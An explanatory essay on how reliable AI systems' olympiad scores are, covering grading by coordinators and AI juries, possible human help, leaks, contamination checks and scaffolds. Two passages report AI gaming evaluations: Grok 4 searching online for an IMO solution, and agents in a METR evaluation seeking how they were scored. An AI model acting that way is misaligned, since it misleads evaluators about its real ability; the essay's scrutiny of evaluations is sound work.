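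Some students gave an example that was correct except for one value, f(2) = 8. When a and b are both 2, 8 would have to divide 2² − 8⁸, which it does not, since 8 divides 8⁸ but not 4. The students could have fixed the example by changing that one number.

Mathematicians could reasonably disagree about how many points to deduct for that, and vEnhance lists it among the cases that the coordinators could have prepared for better. They had spent a lot of time arguing about another deduction that, as far as vEnhance recalls, no student received. Once coordinators have settled such a question, they need to apply the same answer to every script. The 2025 scheme was also so harsh that vEnhance several times called over the problem captain to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

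An outsider without the marking scheme can often tell a finished proof from a hopeless one, but has much less basis for marking a proof that is nearly finished.

### OpenAI's medallists

OpenAI claimed full marks on five problems and none on the sixth, so its three former medallists did not have to award partial credit. They had to decide whether each of the five proofs was complete.

The medallists were well qualified to judge the proofs. They also marked separately before agreeing on a score, which reduced the risk that one confident person would persuade the others to overlook a gap. But OpenAI chose them, and they presumably knew whose work they were reading. OpenAI did not publish their initial marks, so outsiders can't see how often they disagreed.

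In March 2026, before its official entry, NVIDIA reported marks for an earlier model's solutions to the 2025 problems. A single author on the team, who had won IMO gold in 2015, did the marking. The author may have been fair, but the IMO does not let a host country's coordinators mark that country's students, and the same reasoning applies to a company marking its own model.

| Markers | Whose solutions | Marking scheme | Who chose the markers |
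|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinators, in agreement with the team's leader | Students | Confidential scheme approved by the jury | The host, and the student's country |
| IMO coordinators | Google, 2025 | The criteria used for students, according to Google | Unclear |
| Three former IMO medallists | OpenAI, 2025 | No access to the IMO's scheme | OpenAI |
| IMO markers from several countries | RedNote, 2026 | Official standards, according to 网易 | IMO organisers |
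| Three AI models, with human experts for six solutions | Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Written by a model and checked by staff | Anthropic |
| AI models that did not know which system wrote each proof | Eight models, 2026 | Rubric and reference solutions | Cline |

### Juries of AI models

Most unofficial scores from 2026 depend on AI models as markers. These models are cheap and can read thousands of proofs in a weekend, which no group of volunteers could do. A model may also mark proofs well even if it could not have found them, because it works with a rubric and a correct solution.

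To reduce bias, Cline put each proof into an anonymous batch that nobody could alter afterwards. The graders saw the problem, the proof, the rubric and a reference solution, but not the name of the model that wrote the proof. This improves on a company's hand-picked panel in one respect, since graders who don't know whose work they are marking have less opportunity to favour it. They may still recognise the model from the style of its proof.

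Anonymity does not help if all the markers make the same mistake. Suppose each of three models wrongly accepts one flawed proof in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will accept only one flawed proof in a thousand. If they miss the same kinds of gap, all three could accept nearly one in ten, and the second and third markers would catch almost nothing that the first missed.

Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that every model she had asked wrongly assumed that the theory of idempotents, in algebra, works the same way in weak infinite-dimensional categories as in ordinary ones. If those models had been marking a proof with this error, they might all have passed it. Her example comes from specialised research and older models, so shared mistakes are probably rarer on school-level problems in 2026. They are still a good reason to be cautious about Claude Opus 5's marks,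 because two of its three markers came from the same company as Claude Opus 5 itself.

### How often do models and people agree?

Google DeepMind has reported that the marks given by automatic markers built on its Gemini model correlate well with human marks, and it has assembled 1,000 human gradings of proofs for testing such markers. A high correlation means that the model tends to give higher marks to the proofs that people mark higher, but the marks themselves can still differ.

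NVIDIA's 2026 entry shows why marks that correlate with the official ones can still give the wrong total. The company's checking models overestimated the official total of 30 by about two points. If they had given 2 points instead of 1 on both problem 3 and problem 6, their marks would have correlated perfectly with the official ones but added up to two points too many. Had the gold cut-off been 31 instead of 29, the models' total would have been high enough for gold, although the official total was not.

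In Anthropic's test, human experts and the three model markers agreed completely on the six solutions by Claude Opus 5 that the experts read. The human marks are good support for the score of 42.

The experts' check of six proofs is much weaker evidence about the other 18 solutions, which only the models marked. Even if 39% of the solutions that the models passed were flawed, a random sample of six would contain no flawed proof about one time in twenty. The experts found nothing wrong with any of the six, so the true share is probably far lower, but six proofs are too few to establish that. The comparison also could not test whether the models would have caught a bad proof, because the experts found none in the sample.

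How often a jury accepts bad proofs also matters more for weak systems than for strong ones. The table uses invented rates to show what happens when a jury that passes 95% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones marks 1,000 proofs from each of two systems.

| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 100 | 950 |
| Flawed proofs | 900 | 50 |
| Correct proofs that pass | 95 | about 902 |
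| Flawed proofs that pass | 90 | 5 |
| Share of passes that are flawed | 49% | under 1% |

A pass from the same jury is almost always deserved when the system is strong, but only about half the time when it is weak. The problem gets worse if the system uses a model similar to the jury's to choose which attempt to submit, because the jury then sees the attempts it is most likely to pass wrongly.

A score of 7 from a jury of models is fairly reliable when a strong system has solved an easy problem several times. When a weaker system appears to have solved problem 3 of 2026 just once, a human expert should read the proof before anyone adds the points to its total.

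## Could people have helped the systems?

The markers judged the written proofs, while the companies' own employees ran the systems. Those employees could affect the result by translating a problem into a more convenient form, putting hints in the instructions, stopping or restarting the system, choosing which attempt to submit, or tidying the text afterwards. Developers have disclosed a good deal about translation and hints, but much less about what staff did while the systems were working.

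### Translating the problems

People openly helped the systems in 2024. AlphaProof could work only on problems written in Lean, so experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand as soon as they were released, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

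A translator can easily give part of a problem away. The first problem of 2024 was to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers, and students have to find this before they can prove it. If the Lean version reads "prove that these numbers are exactly the even integers", the translator has already supplied the answer, and the system only has to prove it.

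DeepMind's translators left the answers blank, as a team member confirmed in a forum discussion (Wieser 2024, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*). For the four problems that needed an answer, the public model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. For example, the candidate "all integers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. People had written examples to show Gemini what kind of output to produce, but Gemini supplied the answers.

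Even when the answer is left blank, translators can choose among several ways to put a problem into Lean, some of which suit a machine better than others. In the forum thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that a company could privately try several versions until its system made progress with one. He had suggested to the 2025 organisers that an official Lean translation would help, but got no reply. The problem did not arise for OpenAI and Google that year because their systems read the official wording.

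### Hints in the instructions

Luong and Lockhart (2025) disclosed in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google gave its 2025 model a collection of solutions and some tips. How much such tips matter depends on their wording. "Try small cases first" is advice any coach might give for almost every olympiad problem, but "Use induction", placed after a particular problem, reveals which of many methods will work. Google described its tips as general, but a commenter under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* knew of no published prompts from Google or OpenAI.

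The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that DeepMind's Vinay Ramasesh later said a version of Deep Think without the IMO material or the special instructions reached the same score. If so, the material was not necessary for a gold-level score, though it could still have made one more likely. A model that reaches 35 points nine times in ten and one that reaches it half the time can easily get the same score in a single comparison. Ramasesh was also describing another private run, so his statement is only as trustworthy as Google's other statements about its system.

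Even without the tips, people would still have influenced the training. Luong and Lockhart thank 50 named experts for "providing data and evaluations". Their help seems no more objectionable than a student's years of coaching, provided none of them had seen the 2025 problems.

OpenAI reported even less special preparation. Its researcher Aidan McLaughlin said the company had used no IMO-specific context, and another, Jerry Tworek, said it had done "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder (2025). In 2026, Anthropic reported that it had instructed Claude Opus 5 to write a rigorous, self-contained proof.

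### What staff did during the run

The fullest account of a run comes from a podcast interview with OpenAI's three-person team, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The researchers waited for the problems to appear after the students had finished, then entered them at about one in the morning. Noam Brown went to bed, while Sheryl Hsu made sure the systems stayed stable. Alexander Wei followed the model's partial progress and checked its proofs by hand, although the outside medallists would mark them anyway.

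Nothing in the interview suggests that Wei intervened. But he could follow the mathematics and was watching the model work, so he could easily have intervened.

Someone watching a system can help it without typing any mathematical hints, by restarting it whenever it starts on a bad approach. If the system starts on a workable approach one time in five, allowing up to ten starts raises its chance of finding one from 20% to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The watcher may not need to understand the proof. Brown said that the proofs were beyond his ability to grade, but he could still see roughly how the model was doing, because its working contained the word "good" a lot when it seemed confident and many question marks when it did not.

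The missing solution to problem 6 is mild evidence against extensive help. OpenAI spent a lot of computing power on that problem, and the model eventually returned "no answer". Anyone secretly supplying complete solutions could have supplied that one too, although a cautious cheat might leave a problem unsolved to look more believable. Smaller hints might not have been enough for the model to solve it. Wei doubted that he could have solved the problem even with months to think and a big hint about the main idea.

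People can also influence a score by choosing what to submit. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, argued in Jiang's thread that a system making many attempts should itself decide which ones deserve consideration. If people pick the best of a hundred attempts, the score partly measures their ability to recognise a good proof.

Luong and Lockhart report that Google's system combined its parallel lines of work before giving a final answer. OpenAI's model also worked in parallel, but Brown declined to give much detail about the technique, so it isn't clear how the parallel attempts became one proof per problem or whether a person was involved. The "no answer" on problem 6 suggests that the model made at least that decision itself.

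### What the odd style tells us

OpenAI's team considered asking ChatGPT to rewrite the proofs more readably, but posted the originals for transparency. Wei called the proofs' style "a little atrocious". Jiang liked the prose and compared it to someone explaining a proof aloud, but another participant in the thread could not understand the proofs and worried that the score would depend on how generous the marker was.

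The proofs' raw style and faulty grammar make heavy editing unlikely. Wei told Scientific American that some of the solutions are five to ten pages long (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025), and anyone who had reworked them would probably have fixed the grammar. If 90% of untouched proofs would look this raw, but only 5% of heavily edited ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 in favour of "untouched".

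For a short hint, though, the ratio is about 1, because a model given a one-line suggestion would still write up the proof itself, in the same odd style. A commenter under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* found that OpenAI's solution to the first problem took the approach most human solvers would take, while Google's more polished solution took a less intuitive one. OpenAI's model may well have found the usual approach unaided, since people find it too, but the prose would look the same if someone had suggested it.

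Language models normally write fluent prose, so the polish of Google's text is not evidence of editing either. Another commenter in the same discussion did not know whether anyone had cleaned up the text, but guessed that nobody had.

AlphaProof's Lean proofs from 2024 are much stranger than OpenAI's prose. The proof of problem 2 begins by applying induction to the number 12, written as (10)+2. Induction normally proves a statement for a starting value and then shows that each case leads to the next, so applying it to a fixed number is pointless. AlphaProof carried out the whole argument inside the starting case. Floris van Doorn, who pointed this out in the discussion with Wieser, was amazed that a system taking such "stupid steps" had solved the problem. It is very hard to believe that a person wrote that proof. People did add the explanatory comments in the published version, as the team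 readily confirmed when asked.

### Outsiders run the test themselves

A successful test by an outsider is much better evidence that a model had no human help than its prose style is, because the developer's staff don't take part in the test. To help a public model secretly, they would have to notice one customer's request among many, solve the problem and insert the idea into the model's work.

Deedy Das ran tests of this kind in July 2026 and reported that four companies' systems all scored 42. Das is a partner at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, one of the four companies, and so has a financial interest in its success. The results did not favour Anthropic, but an investor in AI may welcome high scores for every company. An outsider can also restart a system or choose among its attempts, just as an employee can.

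Cline's test of eight models is easier to examine because the company published records of the runs, with the solutions and costs. Each model received only the problem, an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution, and a tool for submitting it. Cline did not provide hints or any of the Lean proofs already in circulation, and it checked the records for signs of web browsing. Other models then marked the proofs blind.

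| Model | Score (of 42) | Points on problems 1 to 6 | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | $2.39 |
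| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | $0.23 |

Cline's staff did affect these scores. Their first round exposed faults in the software the models used to submit their work, which the staff fixed to give every model its best chance. The repairs gave the models no information about the mathematics. More importantly, Cline ran several attempts and kept each model's best score on each problem. This is more generous than the practice Myers objected to, because Cline selected the results after it knew the marks.

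Selection matters most for the result in Cline's headline, a gold-level score from DeepSeek V4 Flash for 12 cents. The model fully solved only three problems, worth 21 points, and earned its other nine points in partial credit. Myers warned in Jiang's thread that partial credit on problems 3 and 6 is generally hard to get, and the official markers gave NVIDIA's 2026 entry just one point on each. If Flash had received one point on each, instead of three and two, it would have scored 27, two points below gold level.

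Cline makes the coding assistant in which the models ran, and a gold medal for 12 cents is good publicity for a product that can run cheap models. There is less reason to worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, because its score does not depend on partial credit and Cline links to three other groups that also got full marks with it, using different settings. A set of six proofs costs roughly three dollars, so a reader with doubts can afford to repeat the test.

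### What this means for the private runs

Public models can reach gold level without human help, so human help is no longer needed to explain such results in general. A particular private run may still have involved some. RedNote's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia are different systems from GPT-5.6 Sol, and one company's model reaching gold level does not prove that another company's can. GLM 5.2, for example, scored only 21 points in Cline's test.

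Strong public models make it easier for a person to cheat by secretly helping a system. In 2025, the helper needed to be very good at olympiad mathematics. By the time of the 2026 contest, an employee with no mathematical training could have bought a proof from a rival's model for a few dollars and pasted it in. There is no sign that anyone at RedNote or Huawei did this, but Das's and Cline's runs could not rule it out because they tested other models.

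Anthropic is in a stronger position because it released Claude Opus 5 to the public. Anyone who distrusts its account of the private test can give the model the same problems and have someone else mark the proofs.

In July 2025, outsiders had no comparable test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had all scored below even bronze level on that year's problems, according to The Decoder. Huang and Yang did get Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five problems that month, but their first version included hints such as a suggestion to use induction. The gap between the public and private models' scores could mean that the private models were much better or that people had helped them. Outsiders could not run the private models to find out.

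The result surprised people inside OpenAI too. About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet on gold, and a colleague thought the chance was below one in three. Google's matching score made it somewhat more likely that the ability was real, since otherwise both companies would have had to hide help. But both asked the public to trust their own accounts of what happened.

DeepSeek's release of DeepSeekMath-V2 that November, with a reported gold-level score on the same problems, made their descriptions more believable. But testing DeepSeek's model cannot show whether anyone helped OpenAI's model on the night of the run.

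## Could the systems have seen the problems or solutions beforehand?

A system that already has the solution needs no help from staff while it runs. It could have got the solution from a leak before the exam, from answers that people posted online afterwards, or from an older problem that can be solved with the same idea. A leak would be the most serious, because it would undermine even a perfectly supervised run.

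### Who knows the problems before the exam

For the 2026 contest, countries had to submit their proposed problems by 17 April. Only a team's leader may submit them, through a secure procedure, and the leader must keep them secret. The selection committee then had the proposals for about twelve weeks before the leaders and their observers received the shortlist on 10 July. Coordinators arrived on 12 July, three days before the first paper. IMO rules require everyone who knows the problems to keep them confidential until the whole contest is over. The shortlist stays secret until the end of the next IMO.

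Well over a hundred people know the problems before the students do, and some of them have solutions. While preparing to mark problem 3 in 2025, vEnhance had written out a full solution by six in the morning. Computer-readable copies can also exist. Before the 2024 contest, the chair of the selection committee wrote Lean versions of all the shortlisted problems except the geometry ones, according to Reservoir's *IMO Lean formalization conventions*. Nothing suggests that any company saw those files.

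How a leak could have helped would depend on when it happened. Someone who leaked the proposals in May could not have known which six the leaders would choose, but a company could have trained a model on all of them. A leak in the last five days would have left hardly any time for training, though the company could still have put a solution straight into the model's instructions or reference material. If Google published the collection of solutions it gave its 2025 model, outsiders could check whether it contained any of that year's problems.

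Problems from other contests have leaked. *The cheating scandal rocking the world of elite high school math*, thenote.app's summary of a press report, says that entire papers of the American Mathematics Competitions, which more than 300,000 students enter each year, appeared online before the tests, and that the organiser confirmed this. The IMO is easier to protect because all its students sit the paper in one place.

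A company can also get early access openly, by paying for the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discloses that OpenAI has the solutions to 247 of the 300 problems in the main set and 30 of the 50 in the hardest set. Other developers mostly have only the twelve public samples. Having the solutions does not mean that OpenAI trained on them, but it would be suspicious if an OpenAI model did much better on the problems it has solutions to than on equally hard ones it doesn't. An IMO paper has only six problems, too few for this comparison.

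### Is there any sign of a leak to a company?

There is no known evidence that an AI company had the IMO problems before the contest in 2025 or 2026. The coordinators who criticised the companies in 2025 did not allege a leak. This is some evidence against one, because they knew how the organisers handled the problems and had no wish to protect the companies.

The zeros on problem 6 in 2025 are evidence against a leak of the whole paper with its solutions, and against extensive human help, but they are consistent with a leak of one or two other problems. The full marks in 2026 provide no similar evidence against a leak or human help.

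The proofs might reveal a copied solution. In 2010, a close match with the official booklet raised suspicion about the North Korean team, and anyone can make the same comparison with the proofs that OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and RedNote have published. RedNote's unusual proof of problem 3 is mild evidence that its system didn't copy a standard solution. But if only the problem statements had leaked, the proofs would show no trace of it, because the system would still have written its own proofs, only with days to work on the problems instead of hours.

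### What was online, and when

The problems spread quickly once the students have finished. Joseph Myers posted Lean versions of the 2025 problems in the forum thread *IMO 2025 problem statements* early on 16 July (Myers, 2025). The dates below show how much time there was for solutions to appear before each kind of test.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students' exam | 15 and 16 July | 15 and 16 July |
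| AI developers get the problems | Online, by 16 July | From the organisers, after the students finish |
| Company runs | OpenAI overnight after the problems appeared; Google apparently by 19 July | Within the organisers' time limit |
| First tests of public models | MathArena, results by 17 July | Deedy Das, within about a week |
| Company announcements | OpenAI 19 July, Google 21 July | Huawei 22 July, RedNote the same week |
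| Later model releases | DeepSeekMath-V2, November | Claude Opus 5, 24 July; dots3-note Preview, 14 August |

In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google could realistically have trained a model on solutions to the new problems. *MathArena* notes that developers need much longer than a few days to work new data into training. Google is also unlikely to have copied OpenAI's proofs, since it was already asking for its own to be marked on the day OpenAI's went online.

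Looking up a solution takes seconds, though. OpenAI's team told Sequoia Capital that it started the run only after the problems had appeared online, so other people could have begun posting solutions by then. Trusting the 2025 results therefore requires trusting both companies' statements that their systems had no internet access. In a post reproduced in *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), Noam Brown added that OpenAI's model used no retrieval, which means no program fetched documents for it to read.

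In 2026 the organisers withheld the problems from companies until the students had finished. This protects the students' exam, but it leaves time for solutions to circulate before the AI systems start. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* mentions no ban on internet access among the conditions. NVIDIA reported working without internet access, but it would help to know whether RedNote's tools, and any that Huawei used, included a search engine.

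### Grok 4 looks for the answer

In one documented case, a model searched online for the solution to a 2025 problem. Ralph Furman, whose website Sugaku was also testing models on that year's paper, reported in the thread begun by Myers that xAI's model Grok 4 "explicitly searches for the problem statement and solution online" when used through its app. He saw this in the working that the app displays and posted a screenshot. He had hurried to test the models as soon as the problems came out because he knew of no good way to make sure that they weren't cheating.

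The app is supposed to search the web, and xAI had not presented such answers as an olympiad score, so this was hardly a scandal. But a user who enters an IMO problem and gets a correct proof may be reading a proof that someone else wrote. Furman connected the searches with MathArena's observation that many of Grok 4's first answers were extremely short, often just a final answer with no explanation. A model that had looked up the answer might well reply that way. However, MathArena found that Grok 4 gave similarly short answers on other contests, and the model scored far below gold level on the IMO, so the short answers are weak evidence that it copied successfully.

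Outsiders' scores from 2026 need the same scrutiny. The Standard does not mention whether Das switched off search, so Cline's 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from runs checked for browsing, is better evidence on this point than Das's four scores. A system may also seek help and hide it without its developer knowing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July evaluation had sought information on how they were scored.

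### A perfect physics score with a warning attached

Disabling web search does not stop a model from using solutions it has already seen in training. Yichen Huang ran an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview five times on the theory exam of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, with web search disabled, and marked the answers by hand. All five runs got full marks. But Huang warns in the abstract of *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) that the model might have trained on the problems. Google released the model on 19 February 2026, almost seven months after the students sat the exam on 21 July 2025.

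Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, half a year before the exam, but Huang argues that this doesn't rule out the model having seen the problems or solutions. Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training uses an enormous amount of text, and the cutoff usually refers to the last date of that text. Post-training then improves the model's reasoning with a smaller set of high-quality problems, which can include problems newer than the cutoff. Because pre-training is expensive, companies often build several models on the same pre-trained base, so a model can have an old cutoff and much more recent post-training.

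By the same argument, Claude Opus 5's May 2026 cutoff does not by itself prove that the model had never seen the July problems. The release date is stronger evidence, because Anthropic released the model eight days after the second paper and had tested it before that, which left very little time for further training. DeepSeekMath-V2 came out four months after the 2025 exam, so its gold-level score on that exam needs the same warning as the physics result.

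One detail in Huang's paper is evidence against simple recitation. The official solution to one part of the third problem contains a wrong formula, although its numerical answer is right. Huang had found no public mention of the error. He marked against the corrected formula, and all five runs received full marks, so the agent was not copying the official solution there.

For each part of the second problem, the agent wrote four draft answers and merged them into one, so the five runs produced 20 drafts of each part. In one part, five of the 20 drafts had a mistaken minus sign, which turned a force pushing a mass away from the centre into one pulling it back. Huang suspects that training had made the model too used to springs, which do pull back. A model that had memorised the solution would be unlikely to make this error in a quarter of its drafts. But the model might still have trained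 on the problem and kept only part of the solution, which would be enough to improve its score.

Huang lists only one earlier evaluation on this exam paper that had human marking and no risk of contamination. In it, an agent using the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.5 out of 30. The newer agent scored 6.5 points more, but there is no way to tell how much of the gain comes from a better model and how much, if any, from familiarity with the exam.

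### How MathArena detects contamination

The simplest remedy is to test models on contests held after their release. *MathArena*, run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, does this, asking each model every question four times and averaging the results. Its public leaderboard carries a warning if a model came out after the contest.

MathArena compares results on two years of the same contest to find out whether older scores are inflated. Its main example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US olympiad qualifying round with numerical answers. A model might do worse on the 2025 paper because that paper was harder, so MathArena uses the students' results to adjust for difficulty.

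Suppose that students at a certain rank scored 50% on AIME 2024 and 40% on AIME 2025. A model that scored 40% in 2025 should then have scored about 50% in 2024. If it scored 65%, the harder 2025 paper explains 10 points of the 25-point drop and leaves 15 unexplained. In the actual results, most models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores and the students' results would predict.

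QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stood out for beating its expected AIME 2024 score by nearly 60%. MathArena does not specify whether that is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The model solved 10 of the 30 problems (33.3%) on AIME 2025, so if the two exams were equally hard, it should have solved about 10 in 2024 as well. Instead, it would have solved nearly 16 if the increase is relative, or nearly 28 if it is in percentage points. Either way, MathArena's conclusion of extreme contamination looks reasonable.

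The smaller excesses are harder to interpret. MathArena gives QwQ's 2025 score a margin of error of 8.4 points. The difference between two scores with that margin has a margin of about 12 points, so a 10-point excess in a single model could be luck. The excess in most models is stronger evidence, but they all answered the same questions, and the 2024 paper may have suited machines better than people. MathArena found a much smaller gap on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less well known and so less likely to be in the training data. This would be expected if contamination caused most of the AIME gap.

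A model with an inflated score on the old paper can still do well on new ones. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, days before that year's AIME. At its highest setting, it scored 86.7% on the exam, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of students. Models released before the 2025 IMO, which requires proofs, also solved some of its problems, as Epoch AI points out, and they cannot have trained on solutions that nobody had posted yet.

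MathArena's comparison cannot detect a secret leak, because a leaked problem would look new to everybody except the company that had it. It also misses small amounts of contamination. One familiar problem out of 30 changes an AIME score by about three percentage points, well within the margin of error, but one problem at the IMO is worth seven points and can decide whether a system reaches gold level. An excess also does not show which cause was responsible, since MathArena counts it as contamination even if a developer never trained on the old exam but used it to choose between versions of a model.

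### New papers with old problems

A new exam can contain problems that have appeared before. MathArena used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and reports what it finds, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME and HMMT problems. It found similar problems online, mostly on question-and-answer sites, for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems.

The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Somebody had asked on Quora for which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7, so a model that had read a good answer to that question would only have had to add the results. The problem isn't hard without that answer, because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. This leaves b = 21 and b = 49, and the sum is 70.

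MathArena says that the eight problems were mostly easy and did not affect its overall results. The score of o3-mini, which corresponds to 26 correct answers out of 30, supports this. Even if the model had answered all eight familiar problems correctly from memory, it would still have solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%.

MathArena reports this search only for AIME and HMMT. At the IMO, the team leaders screen the problems for familiarity. Together they know many old problems and can recognise a familiar idea in a new setting, which a search for similar wording may miss.

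Old problems differ in how much they help with a new one. Another problem that MathArena found is to determine the positive integers n for which n + 3 divides n² + 27. It doesn't mention number bases, but the trick is the same: n² + 27 = (n + 3)(n − 3) + 36, so n + 3 must divide 36. A student who learned the trick from one of these problems and used it on the other would not be cheating, and it would be odd to hold a model to a stricter standard. A solver who had seen the Quora question, by contrast, would have hardly any work left to do.

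## How much do computing power, tools and repeated attempts contribute?

In July 2025, Google's public model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 13 out of 42 on that month's IMO problems in one test and solved five of the six problems in another. In the second test, it received two short hints, which later proved unnecessary. The main difference was how the testers organised the model's work. Even without help from staff or prior exposure to the problems, a system's score can therefore depend heavily on how many attempts it makes and how it checks them.

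A system can use computing power to run for longer, to choose among parallel attempts, or to look for mistakes in a draft and repair them. Most olympiad systems do some of each.

### Choosing from 32 drafts

The score of 13 comes from *MathArena*, which tested five public models within days of the exam and added OpenAI's GPT-5 after its release. Each model made four submissions per problem. For each submission, the model wrote 32 drafts and compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament to choose one. Two human judges then marked the winning draft without knowing which model had written it, and MathArena averaged the marks.

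| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total (of 42) | Cost of six submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (added later) | 2.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0 | 16.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0 | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 5.0 | $132 |
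| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.9 | $15 |

A bronze medal required 19 points, so every model fell short even with the tournament. One of the judges looked through some of the raw drafts, found many very weak, and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% (about 4 points) without the tournament. For Gemini, the tournament may therefore have tripled the score. The estimate is one person's impression of a sample, but the effect was clearly large. Epoch AI puts the tournament's extra computing power at ten to a hundred times that of a single attempt.

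Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that none of the five models tested in July produced a completely correct solution. That seems too harsh on Gemini. Epoch AI, which judged it by the best of its four submissions instead of the average, credits it with solving problem 3.

### Why someone has to recognise the right proof

Suppose a model makes 32 independent attempts at a proof, each with a 20% chance of being correct. The probability that all of them fail is 0.8³², or about 0.0008, so the batch contains at least one correct proof about 99.9% of the time, along with an average of about 26 wrong ones.

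In a knockout tournament among 32 draft proofs, a draft has to win five rounds to be selected. If only one draft is correct, and the judge picks it over a flawed draft 80% of the time, it wins all five rounds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The system would therefore discard its only correct proof about two times out of three.

A checker that reads each draft separately may do better. If 200 of 1,000 drafts are correct, and the checker passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, it accepts 180 correct proofs and 80 wrong ones, so 69% of accepted proofs are correct. A second, independent check with the same pass rates leaves 162 correct proofs and 8 wrong ones, raising that share to 95%.

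Repeated attempts and checking work much less well on harder problems. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct instead of 20%, 32 attempts include a correct proof only 28% of the time, and a proof that passes both checks has only a 45% chance of being correct.

Attempts by the same model are not fully independent. A model that averages 20% across many problems might have a 50% chance on two-fifths of them and no chance on the rest. Thirty-two attempts would then solve about 40% of the problems, rather than the 99.9% expected if every attempt had an independent 20% chance. All four of GPT-5's submissions on problem 2 scored zero, although each had won a tournament among 32 drafts. The tournament may have eliminated a good proof, but at least as likely, the drafts kept failing in similar ways.

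### Checking and repairing

A few days after the exam, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) described a six-step scaffold that got much better results from the same model. Yichen Huang later ran the physics olympiad test that produced the perfect scores.

1. First draft. The model writes several solutions. Its instructions put rigour ahead of the final answer and tell it to offer partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
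2. Self-improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of thinking at a time, and it almost always ran out while drafting. Asking it to review and improve the draft gives it another 32,768 tokens to continue the work.
3. Checker's report. The same model, now instructed to act as a strict IMO marker and forbidden to fix anything, goes through the solution line by line. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs more support. One example of a critical error is to conclude from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would make 2 greater than 4.)
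4. Review of the report. The model reads the checker's complaints again to weed out mistaken ones.
5. Correction. The model revises the solution and sends it back to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, much as a researcher might answer a referee.
6. Acceptance. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the checker five times. If serious faults keep coming back, the pipeline rejects it.

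This cycle can correct a draft that is nearly right, which a tournament cannot do because it only chooses among existing drafts. On Problem 2, a geometry problem, for example, Gemini scored zero in all four of MathArena's submissions. In Huang and Yang's test, its first try was almost correct apart from small calculation errors, which the checker found.

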